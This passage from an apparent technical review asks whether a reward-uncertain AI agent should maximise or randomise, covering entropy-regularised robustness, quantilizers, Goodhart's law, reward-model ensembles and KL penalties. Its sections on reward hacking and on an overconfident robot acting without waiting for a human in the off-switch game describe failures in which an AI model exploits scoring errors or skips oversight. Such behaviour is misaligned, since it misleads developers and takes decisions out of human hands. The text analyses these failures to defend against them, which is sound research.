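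The guarantee fails because neither of the agent's two hypotheses is in the set. Hypothesis 1 puts A's reward 4.5 above its mean and B's reward 4.5 below its mean. The average of exp(4.5/τ) and exp(−4.5/τ) is above 1 at every temperature, so even Brekelmans and colleagues' set excludes this change, and it excludes hypothesis 2 for the same reason. The set excludes every change that leaves the average reward over the actions the same.

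Eysenbach and Levine prove conversely that for any set of reward functions, some reward makes the entropy method produce a maximin policy. As with their result about unknown goals, this reward is the logarithm of that policy's own probabilities, so someone has to find the policy first. They also propose an approximation that doesn't require knowing that policy in advance. It searches for a reward whose altered versions cover all the candidates. On ten problems with five actions and five candidate reward functions, it achieved 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60 per cent for choosing uniformly at random. For A and B, it would find the fair coin but guarantee only 0.69, far below the true worst case of 5.

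### Starting from the set instead

A designer can also choose the set of rewards first and work out the penalty from it. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which itself derives sets from penalties, credits Derman and colleagues with this approach. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limit on the overall size of the change as the simplest and most common kind of set. Suppose the adversary can change the two arms that pay 2 and 1 by any amounts whose squares add up to at most ε². The worst case for a policy that takes the better arm with probability p is then

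2p + (1 − p) − ε √(p² + (1 − p)²)

If ε is at most 1, the best policy always takes the better arm. At ε = 2, it takes that arm with probability 0.69. So when the designer chooses the set, the best policy is deterministic until the possible error is larger than the gap between the arms, whereas a softmax policy is random however small the possible error is.

The type of penalty matters too. Brekelmans and colleagues consider a family of divergences that includes KL. With one of them, and rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the best policy takes the better action every time, although the adversary can still alter the rewards. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a bonus for spreading visits over many states. With this bonus, the adversary's change to the rewards in a state depends on how often the agent visits that state, whereas under the usual entropy bonus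 it depends only on the action probabilities there.

All of this is harder to apply to a reward posterior, where each hypothesis specifies the reward in every state. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), existing results that equate penalties with robustness cover only rectangular sets, in which the adversary can change the reward in one place without limiting its changes elsewhere. The paper instead studies errors that are linked across states.

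An entropy bonus can still help in practice when the reward is wrong. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) reports experiments in which soft actor-critic was trained on altered rewards for two simulated control tasks and then tested on the true rewards. Some entropy gave better results than none, but too much made them worse. A designer can't use the theorem to choose the right amount in advance, because it doesn't specify how wrong the reward is likely to be.

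### When the environment changes

In 2021, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* extended Eysenbach and Levine's earlier argument to an adversary that changes how the environment works. Changing a transition probability multiplies the weight of some runs in the expected return by a factor. Taking logarithms turns that factor into a term added to the reward, so the earlier result applies.

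To be robust for a reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which is log r divided by the number of steps, plus a term that is larger where the next state is less predictable. The rewards must be positive, and the designer needs to know the dynamics to calculate the second term, unless the next state is equally unpredictable everywhere. The theorem then gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on.

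Their experiments are easier to interpret than the theorem. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, some of which avoided the obstacle. When the researchers instead knocked the puck out of place partway through, only the policy trained with the largest weight on the entropy bonus could cope with large displacements.

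In another task, a robot had to put a peg in a hole, and an optimiser moved the hole to wherever each policy did worst. Eysenbach (2021) reports in a summary of the work, *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, that both policies always succeeded when the hole moved by up to 1 cm. With shifts of up to 2 cm, the standard policy almost never succeeded, while the entropy-trained policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. Neither could handle larger shifts. On tasks where the robot's mass changed after training, the entropy method with a large entropy weight did about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness. Eysenbach doesn't claim that it will outperform such methods in general.

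Using many routes helps for the same reason as tossing a coin between A and B. An obstacle that blocks one route leaves others open. But the standard agent had never trained with obstacles. If the designer could say how likely an obstacle was in each place, some deterministic policy would do at least as well on average as any random one. Eysenbach's other explanation is that an agent that adds noise to its actions practices recovering from disturbances. That practice might remain useful after the noise is gone.

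Adding noise to a standard policy is a poor substitute for training with an entropy bonus. In a navigation task with penalized regions, the added noise got the agent around a new obstacle but also pushed it into those regions. The entropy-trained policy was nearly deterministic close to them and more random where it had room to vary.

A further experiment provides little evidence about robustness. On four control tasks, Eysenbach and Levine scored each policy on its worst-case reward and found that only the entropy-trained policies did well. But that worst-case reward is r − log π, whose expected total is the entropy-regularised objective itself, so only the entropy-trained agents had been trained to maximise the quantity used to score them.

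### Where to apply risk aversion

A worst-case objective is an extreme form of caution. A milder form uses a curve such as the square root, which gives more weight to a gain from 0 to 5 than to a gain from 5 to 10. Whether this favours a random policy depends on what the agent takes the square root of.

Suppose it first calculates its expected reward under each hypothesis, and then averages the square roots over its beliefs. With A and B, it maximises

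0.55 √(10q) + 0.45 √(10(1 − q))

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = (0.55/0.45)², so the agent should take A with probability 0.599. This policy scores 2.25, compared with 1.74 for always taking A.

Now suppose it takes the square root of the payoff it actually receives. Each payoff is either 10 or 0, so the objective becomes

√10 × [0.55q + 0.45(1 − q)]

This is linear in q, so always taking A is best. The agent's aversion to low payoffs and its beliefs are unchanged.

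In the first calculation, the agent treats a coin toss between 10 and 0 as equivalent to a guaranteed 5, but doesn't treat its uncertainty about the hypotheses the same way. This difference makes little sense for a single choice, where the agent receives 10 or 0 either way. It makes more sense if the agent chooses many times under the same hypothesis and cares about its average payoff. But then it can get the same split without randomizing, for example by taking A six times in every ten.

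### Risk measures that reward a coin toss

Financial risk measures can also favour randomness, even when all the probabilities are known. In an example by Delage and colleagues, a manager must choose one of five projects, each equally likely to turn out well or badly. A manager who maximises the expected value picks project 5 and gains nothing from a coin. Suppose instead that the manager uses the mean semi-variance, which is the average squared shortfall below the mean, minus the mean itself. Lower is better. Three of the projects, with values in millions of dollars, are:

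| Project | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Mean semi-variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | −0.53 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 1.13 |

Project 2 is the best single choice. But picking project 1 with 81 per cent probability and project 4 with 19 per cent lowers the measure to −0.69, even though project 4 scores badly on its own.

This result reflects the measure more than the value of randomness. Cutting project 4's good outcome from $5.39 million to $2 million would improve its mean semi-variance from 1.13 to −0.40, because the bad outcome would then be closer to the mean. A manager who followed the measure would therefore give up $3.39 million in the good outcome.

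Delage and colleagues give two conditions under which flipping a coin can't reduce risk when the probabilities are known. One is that the risk of a mixture is never lower than the lowest risk among the options in it, which holds for most risk measures. The other is that the risk measure is convex and the manager can choose any blend of two options, such as putting part of the budget into each project, so a blend can replace the coin. Without the entropy bonus, the investor in Au's problem gains nothing from a coin either, because the target is fixed, unlike a mean that changes with the policy, and the objective is therefore an ordinary expected value.

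The result changes when the probabilities themselves are uncertain and the manager cares about the worst case. Delage and colleagues prove that, for any risk measure that is averse to this kind of uncertainty and meets a mild continuity condition, there is some decision problem in which a random choice beats every definite choice. In a second version of the example, an adversary with a limited budget can shift the odds against the projects. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of 0.50. (The paper names project 5, but its formula gives project 1.) Choosing among projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent raises this to 1.48, because the adversary can't fully spoil all three.

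### Budgets and hard limits

Sometimes an agent needs a random policy to use its full budget. Suppose A consumes 4 units of fuel and B consumes 1, and the agent may use at most 2 units on average. Always taking A exceeds the limit, and always taking B leaves fuel unused. Taking A one third of the time uses exactly 2 units on average and raises the expected reward from 4.5 to 4.83.

The budget cuts off part of the polytope of visit frequencies. This creates new corners on the edges between sharp policies, and the best point may be one of them. By the earlier counting argument, one budget adds one equation, so at most one more visit frequency has to be positive. The agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Any need to randomise here comes from the budget rather than from uncertainty about the reward, and the agent can still plan with the mean reward.

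A designer can also require a minimum expected reward under each hypothesis. If the minimum is 3, the best policy takes A with probability 0.7 and averages 5.2, while both sharp policies fail the requirement. The 0.7 policy is a compromise between the Bayesian choice, which averages 5.5, and the fair coin, which guarantees an expected reward of 5.

Randomness helps in these cases because the limits apply to averages. If the agent could never use more than 2 units of fuel at once, it could not take A. More generally, if a limit must hold in every run, every sharp rule that a random policy might draw must respect it, so the agent can follow the best of those rules.

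Entropy-regularised policies have particular trouble with hard limits because they sometimes take forbidden actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study agents that must stay out of certain states, such as the bottom of a cliff. They prove that a large enough penalty for entering those states makes the risk from an entropy-regularised policy as small as one likes, but no finite penalty removes it. They solve this by training with the entropy bonus and then always taking the most probable action, which is completely safe if the penalty is large enough.

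Training at a higher temperature can also make an agent more robust. When the agent must avoid a cliff, fewer actions are safe near the edge, so it can gain less entropy there, and a higher temperature makes it keep its distance. In one test, a simulated pendulum earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees but had to avoid falling. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright, and their most probable actions kept the pendulum up under stronger random disturbances. Higher temperatures also made a hopping robot more robust, but it moved more slowly and in some cases learned to stand still.

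## Should an AI system that is unsure of its goal maximise or soften its choices?

An AI system that is unsure of its goal should maximise expected reward if its beliefs about the goal are right. Softening its choices means deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring action, and the argument for doing so is that those beliefs may be wrong. The dispute centres on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Research improves at first, but then the staff fill journals with variations of the same paper.

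### Why correct beliefs are enough

Suppose an agent has a score U(a) for each action, and the score equals the action's true value V(a) plus an error. The error averages zero whatever the true values are, so the score of any one action is right on average. Now let A be the action with the highest score. For any given true values, the highest score is on average at least as high as the highest true value, so

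E[U(A)] ≥ E[max V] ≥ E[V(A)]

where E is the average over the true values and the errors. By picking the highest score, the agent tends to pick an action with a lucky error, and the result disappoints it.

An agent with correct beliefs avoids this disappointment. It works out f(u, a), the expected true value of action a given all the scores u, and takes the action B for which this is highest. Since the scores determine B,

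E[f(U, B)] = E[E[V(B) | U]] = E[V(B)]

The left side is what the agent predicts and the right side is what it gets. No other random or deterministic rule based on the same scores has a higher expected true value.

For example, suppose an agent scores ten actions, and each score is the action's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score is 2.18, but the true value of that action is 1.09. An agent with correct beliefs knows that half the variation in the scores is error, so it halves every score. Halving doesn't change which action scores highest, so the agent takes the same action but expects 1.09 from it on average.

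The correction can change the decision if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one score in a hundred is faulty, its error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and the agent can't tell which scores these are.

| Score | Expected true value, ignoring faults | Expected true value, allowing for faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

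A score of 8 is almost certainly faulty, so an agent that allows for faults always prefers an action that scores 4 to one that scores 8.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends critically on how likely extreme errors are. When the gap between the measure and the goal has a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

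### When to pursue the likeliest goal

Maximising expected reward can look reckless when an agent is unsure which of two goals is right. Suppose a robot stands between two squares. Under the first hypothesis it earns 1 for every turn it spends on the left square, and under the second it earns 1 for every turn on the right square. If it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.501, it should go left and stay there, which seems to ignore the second hypothesis almost completely.

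This is reasonable if the two goals are equally easy to pursue and the robot can only serve one at a time. A robot that walked back and forth between the squares would spend half its turns in the middle, where neither hypothesis gives any reward. Before anyone knew which hypothesis would be slightly favoured, a supporter of either one would have preferred the robot to commit to a single goal.

Pursuing only the most likely goal is a mistake if one option serves both goals well enough, as C did in the three-action example. But an option can also have the highest mean reward even though it is bad under one hypothesis. If a third square gave a reward of 1.5 under the first hypothesis and −0.1 under the second, its mean reward would be 0.70, so the robot should go there instead.

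The best policy also depends on how rewards accumulate. If each additional turn on a square gives slightly less reward than the one before, the robot should keep returning to both squares. It can follow a fixed schedule to hedge between the two hypotheses over time in this way.

A more serious problem is that the scale of the candidate rewards affects the result. Suppose the agent gives the correct reward function a probability of 0.9 and can earn at most 1 under it. A second candidate has a probability of only 0.1, but the agent can easily earn 20 under it. The expected reward is 0.9 from pursuing the first and 2 from pursuing the second, so the agent chooses the second. This is correct if 20 on the second scale is worth twenty times as much as 1 on the first. If the scales are arbitrary, the designer should first put the candidates on a common scale.

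### When the beliefs are wrong

All of this assumes that the agent's probabilities are right, or at least that the correct reward function is among the candidates and has a reasonable weight. Designers have no general way to ensure this. Averaging several wrong reward functions produces another reward function, which may also be wrong.

Evidence alone may not fix the problem. The remaining candidates all fit the same evidence, so they tend to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. An agent that searches widely for the highest mean may therefore choose an unfamiliar action. Suppose the agent gives the correct reward function a probability of 0.4. An unfamiliar action has a reward of −10 under that function and 10 under every other candidate, while a familiar action has a reward of 1 under all of them. The unfamiliar action has a mean of 2, so the agent takes it. If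 0.4 is the right probability, this is a good bet. But if the designer's method of learning rewards systematically gave the correct function too little weight, the choice is an error, and a maximiser's search will find errors of this kind.

The way a reward is learned can introduce such errors. Reward models are networks that learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. Pitis describes a result by Xu and colleagues showing that a standard reward model systematically ranks answers wrongly when one kind of answer has many near-copies among the candidates.

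The agent can also leave out something that matters. In Neth's example, the world has two good features, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An agent that maximises x alone ends up with a true value of 4.25, although 6.64 was possible. We can extend the example to an agent that is sure x matters but gives y only some probability of mattering. It then maximises x plus that probability times y:

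| Probability that y matters, according to the agent | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Even a rough guess of 0.5 recovers nearly all the value without randomising. But if the agent gives y a probability below 1/19, it leaves y at zero, just like an agent that has never considered y. Neth points out that optimising an incomplete measure isn't always harmful. If x and y both start at 3, maximising x lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it raises the true value from 4 to 4.25.

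### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer for cases where the score may leave out something important. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, for example the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

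Let γ(a) be the trusted distribution and P(a) the quantilizer's own probabilities. Restricting the draw to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of the remaining actions by 1/q, so P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent of a trusted distribution can do at most 10 times as much expected harm as drawing from the whole distribution would, whatever the harm is and whichever actions cause it.

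This guarantee depends on randomness. Suppose the trusted distribution makes 1,000 actions equally likely and one of them causes hidden harm of 500, so the expected harm is 0.5. If the harmful action has the highest score, a maximiser takes it and causes harm of 500. A quantilizer that draws from the top ten actions takes it one time in ten, for an expected harm of 50. Any sharp policy has the maximiser's weakness, since the one action it takes could be the harmful one.

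Taylor also shows that no other policy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. To satisfy the limit for every possible cost, a policy can't give any action more than 1/q times its trusted probability, because that action might cause all the harm. Within this cap, a policy maximises expected utility by giving each action as much probability as it can, starting with the highest-scoring, until none is left to assign. A quantilizer does this.

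So the argument for random choice rests on distrust of the agent's beliefs, not on how spread out they are. The designer picks q according to how far the score might be wrong. An agent that is certain of its score will follow the same policy as one that gets the same score by averaging two conflicting hypotheses. If the designer could say how likely each action was to cause hidden harm, the agent could subtract the expected harm from each score and maximise the result. The quantilizer is useful when nobody can supply those probabilities, so it is similar to the worst-case rules in the previous section.

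The earlier example with faulty scores shows what softening can gain and lose. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, ten of them with faulty scores, and the agent trusts all actions equally. The average true values are roughly:

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Pick any action at random | 0 |
| Pick at random from the 100 highest scores | 1.2 |
| Pick at random from the 10 highest scores | 1.3 |
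| Take the highest score | 0.2 |
| Take the highest expected value, allowing for faults | 1.9 |

An agent that doesn't know about the faults does much better by quantilizing than by maximising, but an agent that knows about them does better still by maximising. Even without that knowledge, the higher average doesn't depend on randomness, since always taking the tenth-highest score would give about 1.7. Drawing at random adds only protection against a harm that could come from any single action.

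A softmax policy wouldn't help much here. The highest score averages about 15, and at a temperature of 1, an action with that score is e¹¹, or about 60,000, times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 4. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) found a similar difference in a simulated grid. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while one to four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, an ordinary learning agent was spending almost all its time on the false tile. A softmax agent earned only slightly more true reward. A quantilizing agent earned much more, though its results varied more from run to run and its best setting depended on the number of good tiles.

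According to MIRI, quantilizers also have limits, because they depend strongly on the trusted distribution and behave poorly when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, each drawn from the top eighth. If a harm arises only from a particular pair of actions, that pair can become 64 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Drawing once from the top eighth of all pairs would limit the factor to 8, but the agent would have to plan both choices together.

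The guarantee also covers only hidden harms. Ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms. A quantilizer could then multiply the harms and lose the benefits.

### Putting the caution into the beliefs

Someone who favours maximising can reply that any good reason for caution belongs in the agent's beliefs. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes this argument against agents that maximise the minimum over several possible utility functions. If we know why the minimum would work better, we can use that knowledge to improve the weighted average of those functions, so that the agent can weigh the danger against other gains.

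Maximising the minimum can also go badly wrong by itself. Suppose one of the candidate utility functions is already very low. Such an agent would let all the others fall almost as low in exchange for a tiny chance of improving the worst one. An agent that maximises a weighted average would reject that trade.

The essay acknowledges two difficulties. If the agent's description of the world omits a key variable, no weighting of the remaining variables will protect it. People may also go wrong by being too elaborate when they try to write down all their preferences, so a cruder rule may be safer in practice. Distrust of such elaborate specifications also motivates the quantilizer. The argument shows that an ideal set of beliefs makes softening unnecessary, but it doesn't help a designer who can't construct one.

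### Asking instead of randomising

Uncertainty about the goal can make an agent more cautious without making it random. The off-switch game is a simple model of this. A robot is considering an action worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows whether the action is good.

Suppose a robot believes an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should therefore wait every time, even though it is unsure whether the action is good. If it waited with probability d and otherwise acted, its expected value would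 be 2 + 4d, which is highest when d is 1.

Waiting helps because the robot is uncertain. If it knew that the action was worth exactly 2, it would gain nothing by letting the human decide. As in the earlier examples with learning, the mean reward alone doesn't determine what the agent should do, because the human's decision adds information that the robot lacks.

This only works if the robot doubts itself more than it doubts the human. Suppose the robot believes the action is good with probability p, and the human makes the right decision with probability c. Then waiting is worth 10(p + c − 1) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot should act without waiting whenever p is greater than c. (It should switch itself off if both values are negative.)

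Wrong beliefs are therefore dangerous here as well. If the true probability is 0.6 but the robot believes it is 0.97, it will act instead of waiting for a human who is right 95 per cent of the time. Acting has an expected value of 2, compared with 5.5 for waiting. If the designer made the robot toss a coin to choose between the two, the expected value would rise to 3.75. The coin helps only because it sometimes overrides a mistaken belief, and a fixed rule to wait would do better.

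### Averaging several reward models

The same choice arises when developers train language models on learned rewards. A model can find answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not. A common defence is to score each answer with an ensemble, or group, of reward models. If we treat the members as equally likely hypotheses, their average is the mean reward. The objective remains linear, so averaging can change which answer is best, but it is no reason to make the language model vary its answers.

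Averaging removes only those errors that the members don't share. Suppose the errors of J reward models each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². In one test with real reward models, four models reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

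They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member of an ensemble overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Agreement among the members is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and a posterior built from their scores could be narrow but wrong.

Afrin and Shihab tested this on mathematics problems for schoolchildren. They had a small language model generate up to 32 answers to each of 320 problems, then selected the answer that the reward models scored highest. They used 120 of the problems for the final comparison. With all 32 answers, selecting by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of these problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct answer among the 32. Compared with a single reward model, using all five raised the share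 of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. The score also overstated the quality of the selected answer by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1.

More cautious ways of combining the five scores made little difference, and none was reliably better than the plain average. Taking the lowest score selected a correct answer for 10.8 per cent of the problems, one problem more than taking the average. The language model rarely solved these problems, though, so the test might miss modest differences that would show up with a stronger model.

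Selecting the best of 32 answers also provides some of the protection of a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 32, so selection makes it at most 32 times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Training a model directly on the scores has no such limit.

The shared error is hard to measure outside mathematics. When Afrin and Shihab compared two further reward models as stand-ins for true quality, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. On the mathematics problems, where they could check the answers, they calculated that a useful statistical guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of answers, but they had only 80.

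### Scoring answers pessimistically

Developers can also lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula. In place of the mean, they use

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over the agent's beliefs about the reward r. It is the mirror image of the formula in K-learning, which raised the value of uncertain actions. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that the agent considers possible. If the beliefs follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus σ²/(2β).

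In the three-action example with β = 1, the pessimistic scores are 0.80 for A, 0.60 for B and 6 for C. Each action still has a single score, and C's is the highest, so an agent that maximises the pessimistic score takes C every time. The uncertainty changes the scores but doesn't make the policy random.

If we add a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy and a temperature of 1, the pessimistic agent takes C with probability 0.99, compared with 0.55 when it uses the mean rewards. Taking account of uncertainty makes the policy less random here because the agent is uncertain about the rewards of A and B but sure of C's. If all three rewards were equally uncertain and kept their means, pessimism would lower their scores by similar amounts and have much less effect on the policy.

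Scoring each answer by its own worst case also removes the benefit of tossing a coin. Without C, the coin guaranteed an expected reward of 5, because A and B can't both fail. Scoring A and B separately leaves that fact out. The lowest possible reward is 0 for each, so any mixture of them also scores 0.

Hahami and colleagues present only theory. Their preferred rule, the formula for a normal distribution, gives A a value of 5.5 − 24.75/2, or about −6.9, although A's reward is never below 0. They warn about this problem but still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because five reward models are too few to estimate anything more detailed. Even the variance estimate would typically be off by about 71 per cent. For simplicity, they also set β equal to the weight on the KL penalty, but acknowledge that β reflects doubt about the reward, while the KL weight limits how far the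 model moves from its reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) likewise combines the lowest estimate from an ensemble with a separate KL penalty.

### How a KL penalty resembles a quantilizer

A KL penalty gives nearly the same protection as a quantilizer if the rewards are based on rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each answer's score with its rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Only the top 23 per cent of answers then become more likely when the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the top 5 per cent when it is 0.01, and the top 1 per cent when it is 0.001.

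From the formula for the KL-penalised policy, we can also work out how much more likely an answer can become. With ranks as rewards and a weight of β, the best answer's probability rises by a factor of

1 / (β(1 − exp(−1/β)))

For β = 0.1 the cap is almost exactly 10, the same as for a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent. So any hidden harm is, in expectation, at most about 10 times its level under the reference model.

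With ordinary scores, a KL penalty sets no fixed cap on how much more likely an answer can become. If the reference model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then at a temperature of 1 a rare answer with a faulty score of 8 becomes about 1,800 times as likely. A KL penalty therefore protects against large errors in the reward only if something else limits the scores.

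### What training does to the variety of answers

Recent work on language models has measured the variety of their answers more often than their uncertainty about the reward. Much of it concerns problems in mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answer and the reward is known. Training on such rewards often makes a model's answers less varied. We would expect this from the theory, since the reward itself is no higher for varied answers.

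*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained models are more likely than the original model to be right on a single attempt, but often do worse when only one of many attempts has to succeed. Suppose the original model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With twenty attempts, it solves 88 per cent of problems. A trained model that always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest does better with one attempt but worse with twenty. If users will make twenty attempts, training for a single attempt uses the wrong objective. This is a good reason to preserve variety, but it would apply even if the model were certain of the reward.

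Researchers disagree about how well the KL penalty preserves variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling throughout training without the penalty. With it, the model keeps some of its original variety but scores lower on the training problems. The penalty helps if the original model is capable but can limit a weak one.

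*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that success over many attempts declined both with and without the usual KL penalty. The form of the penalty may explain why it didn't prevent the decline. If a model drops answers that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only log 2, or about 0.69, times its weight. If we swap the two policies in the KL divergence, the penalty for dropping any answer completely is infinite. The paper proposes using other divergences to keep more of the original answers.

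A small KL penalty has a modest effect even when the reward itself favours certainty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards that come from the model's own outputs, such as its certainty about its answer. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse in response length and led to higher entropy at the end of training than training without the penalty.

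An entropy bonus doesn't reliably prevent the loss of variety either. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that adding one with a fixed weight is not enough. With a bonus for variety among whole answers, the exact solution would give equally good answers equal probability, however small the bonus's weight. So if a model trained with such a bonus still settles on one of several equally good answers, the training process is more likely to be the cause than the objective.

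The training data also affects how random a model becomes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training sets of equal size, some drawn at random and others chosen to be less diverse. In all but one comparison, models trained on the less diverse sets had lower entropy. Models trained on smaller sets also had lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.
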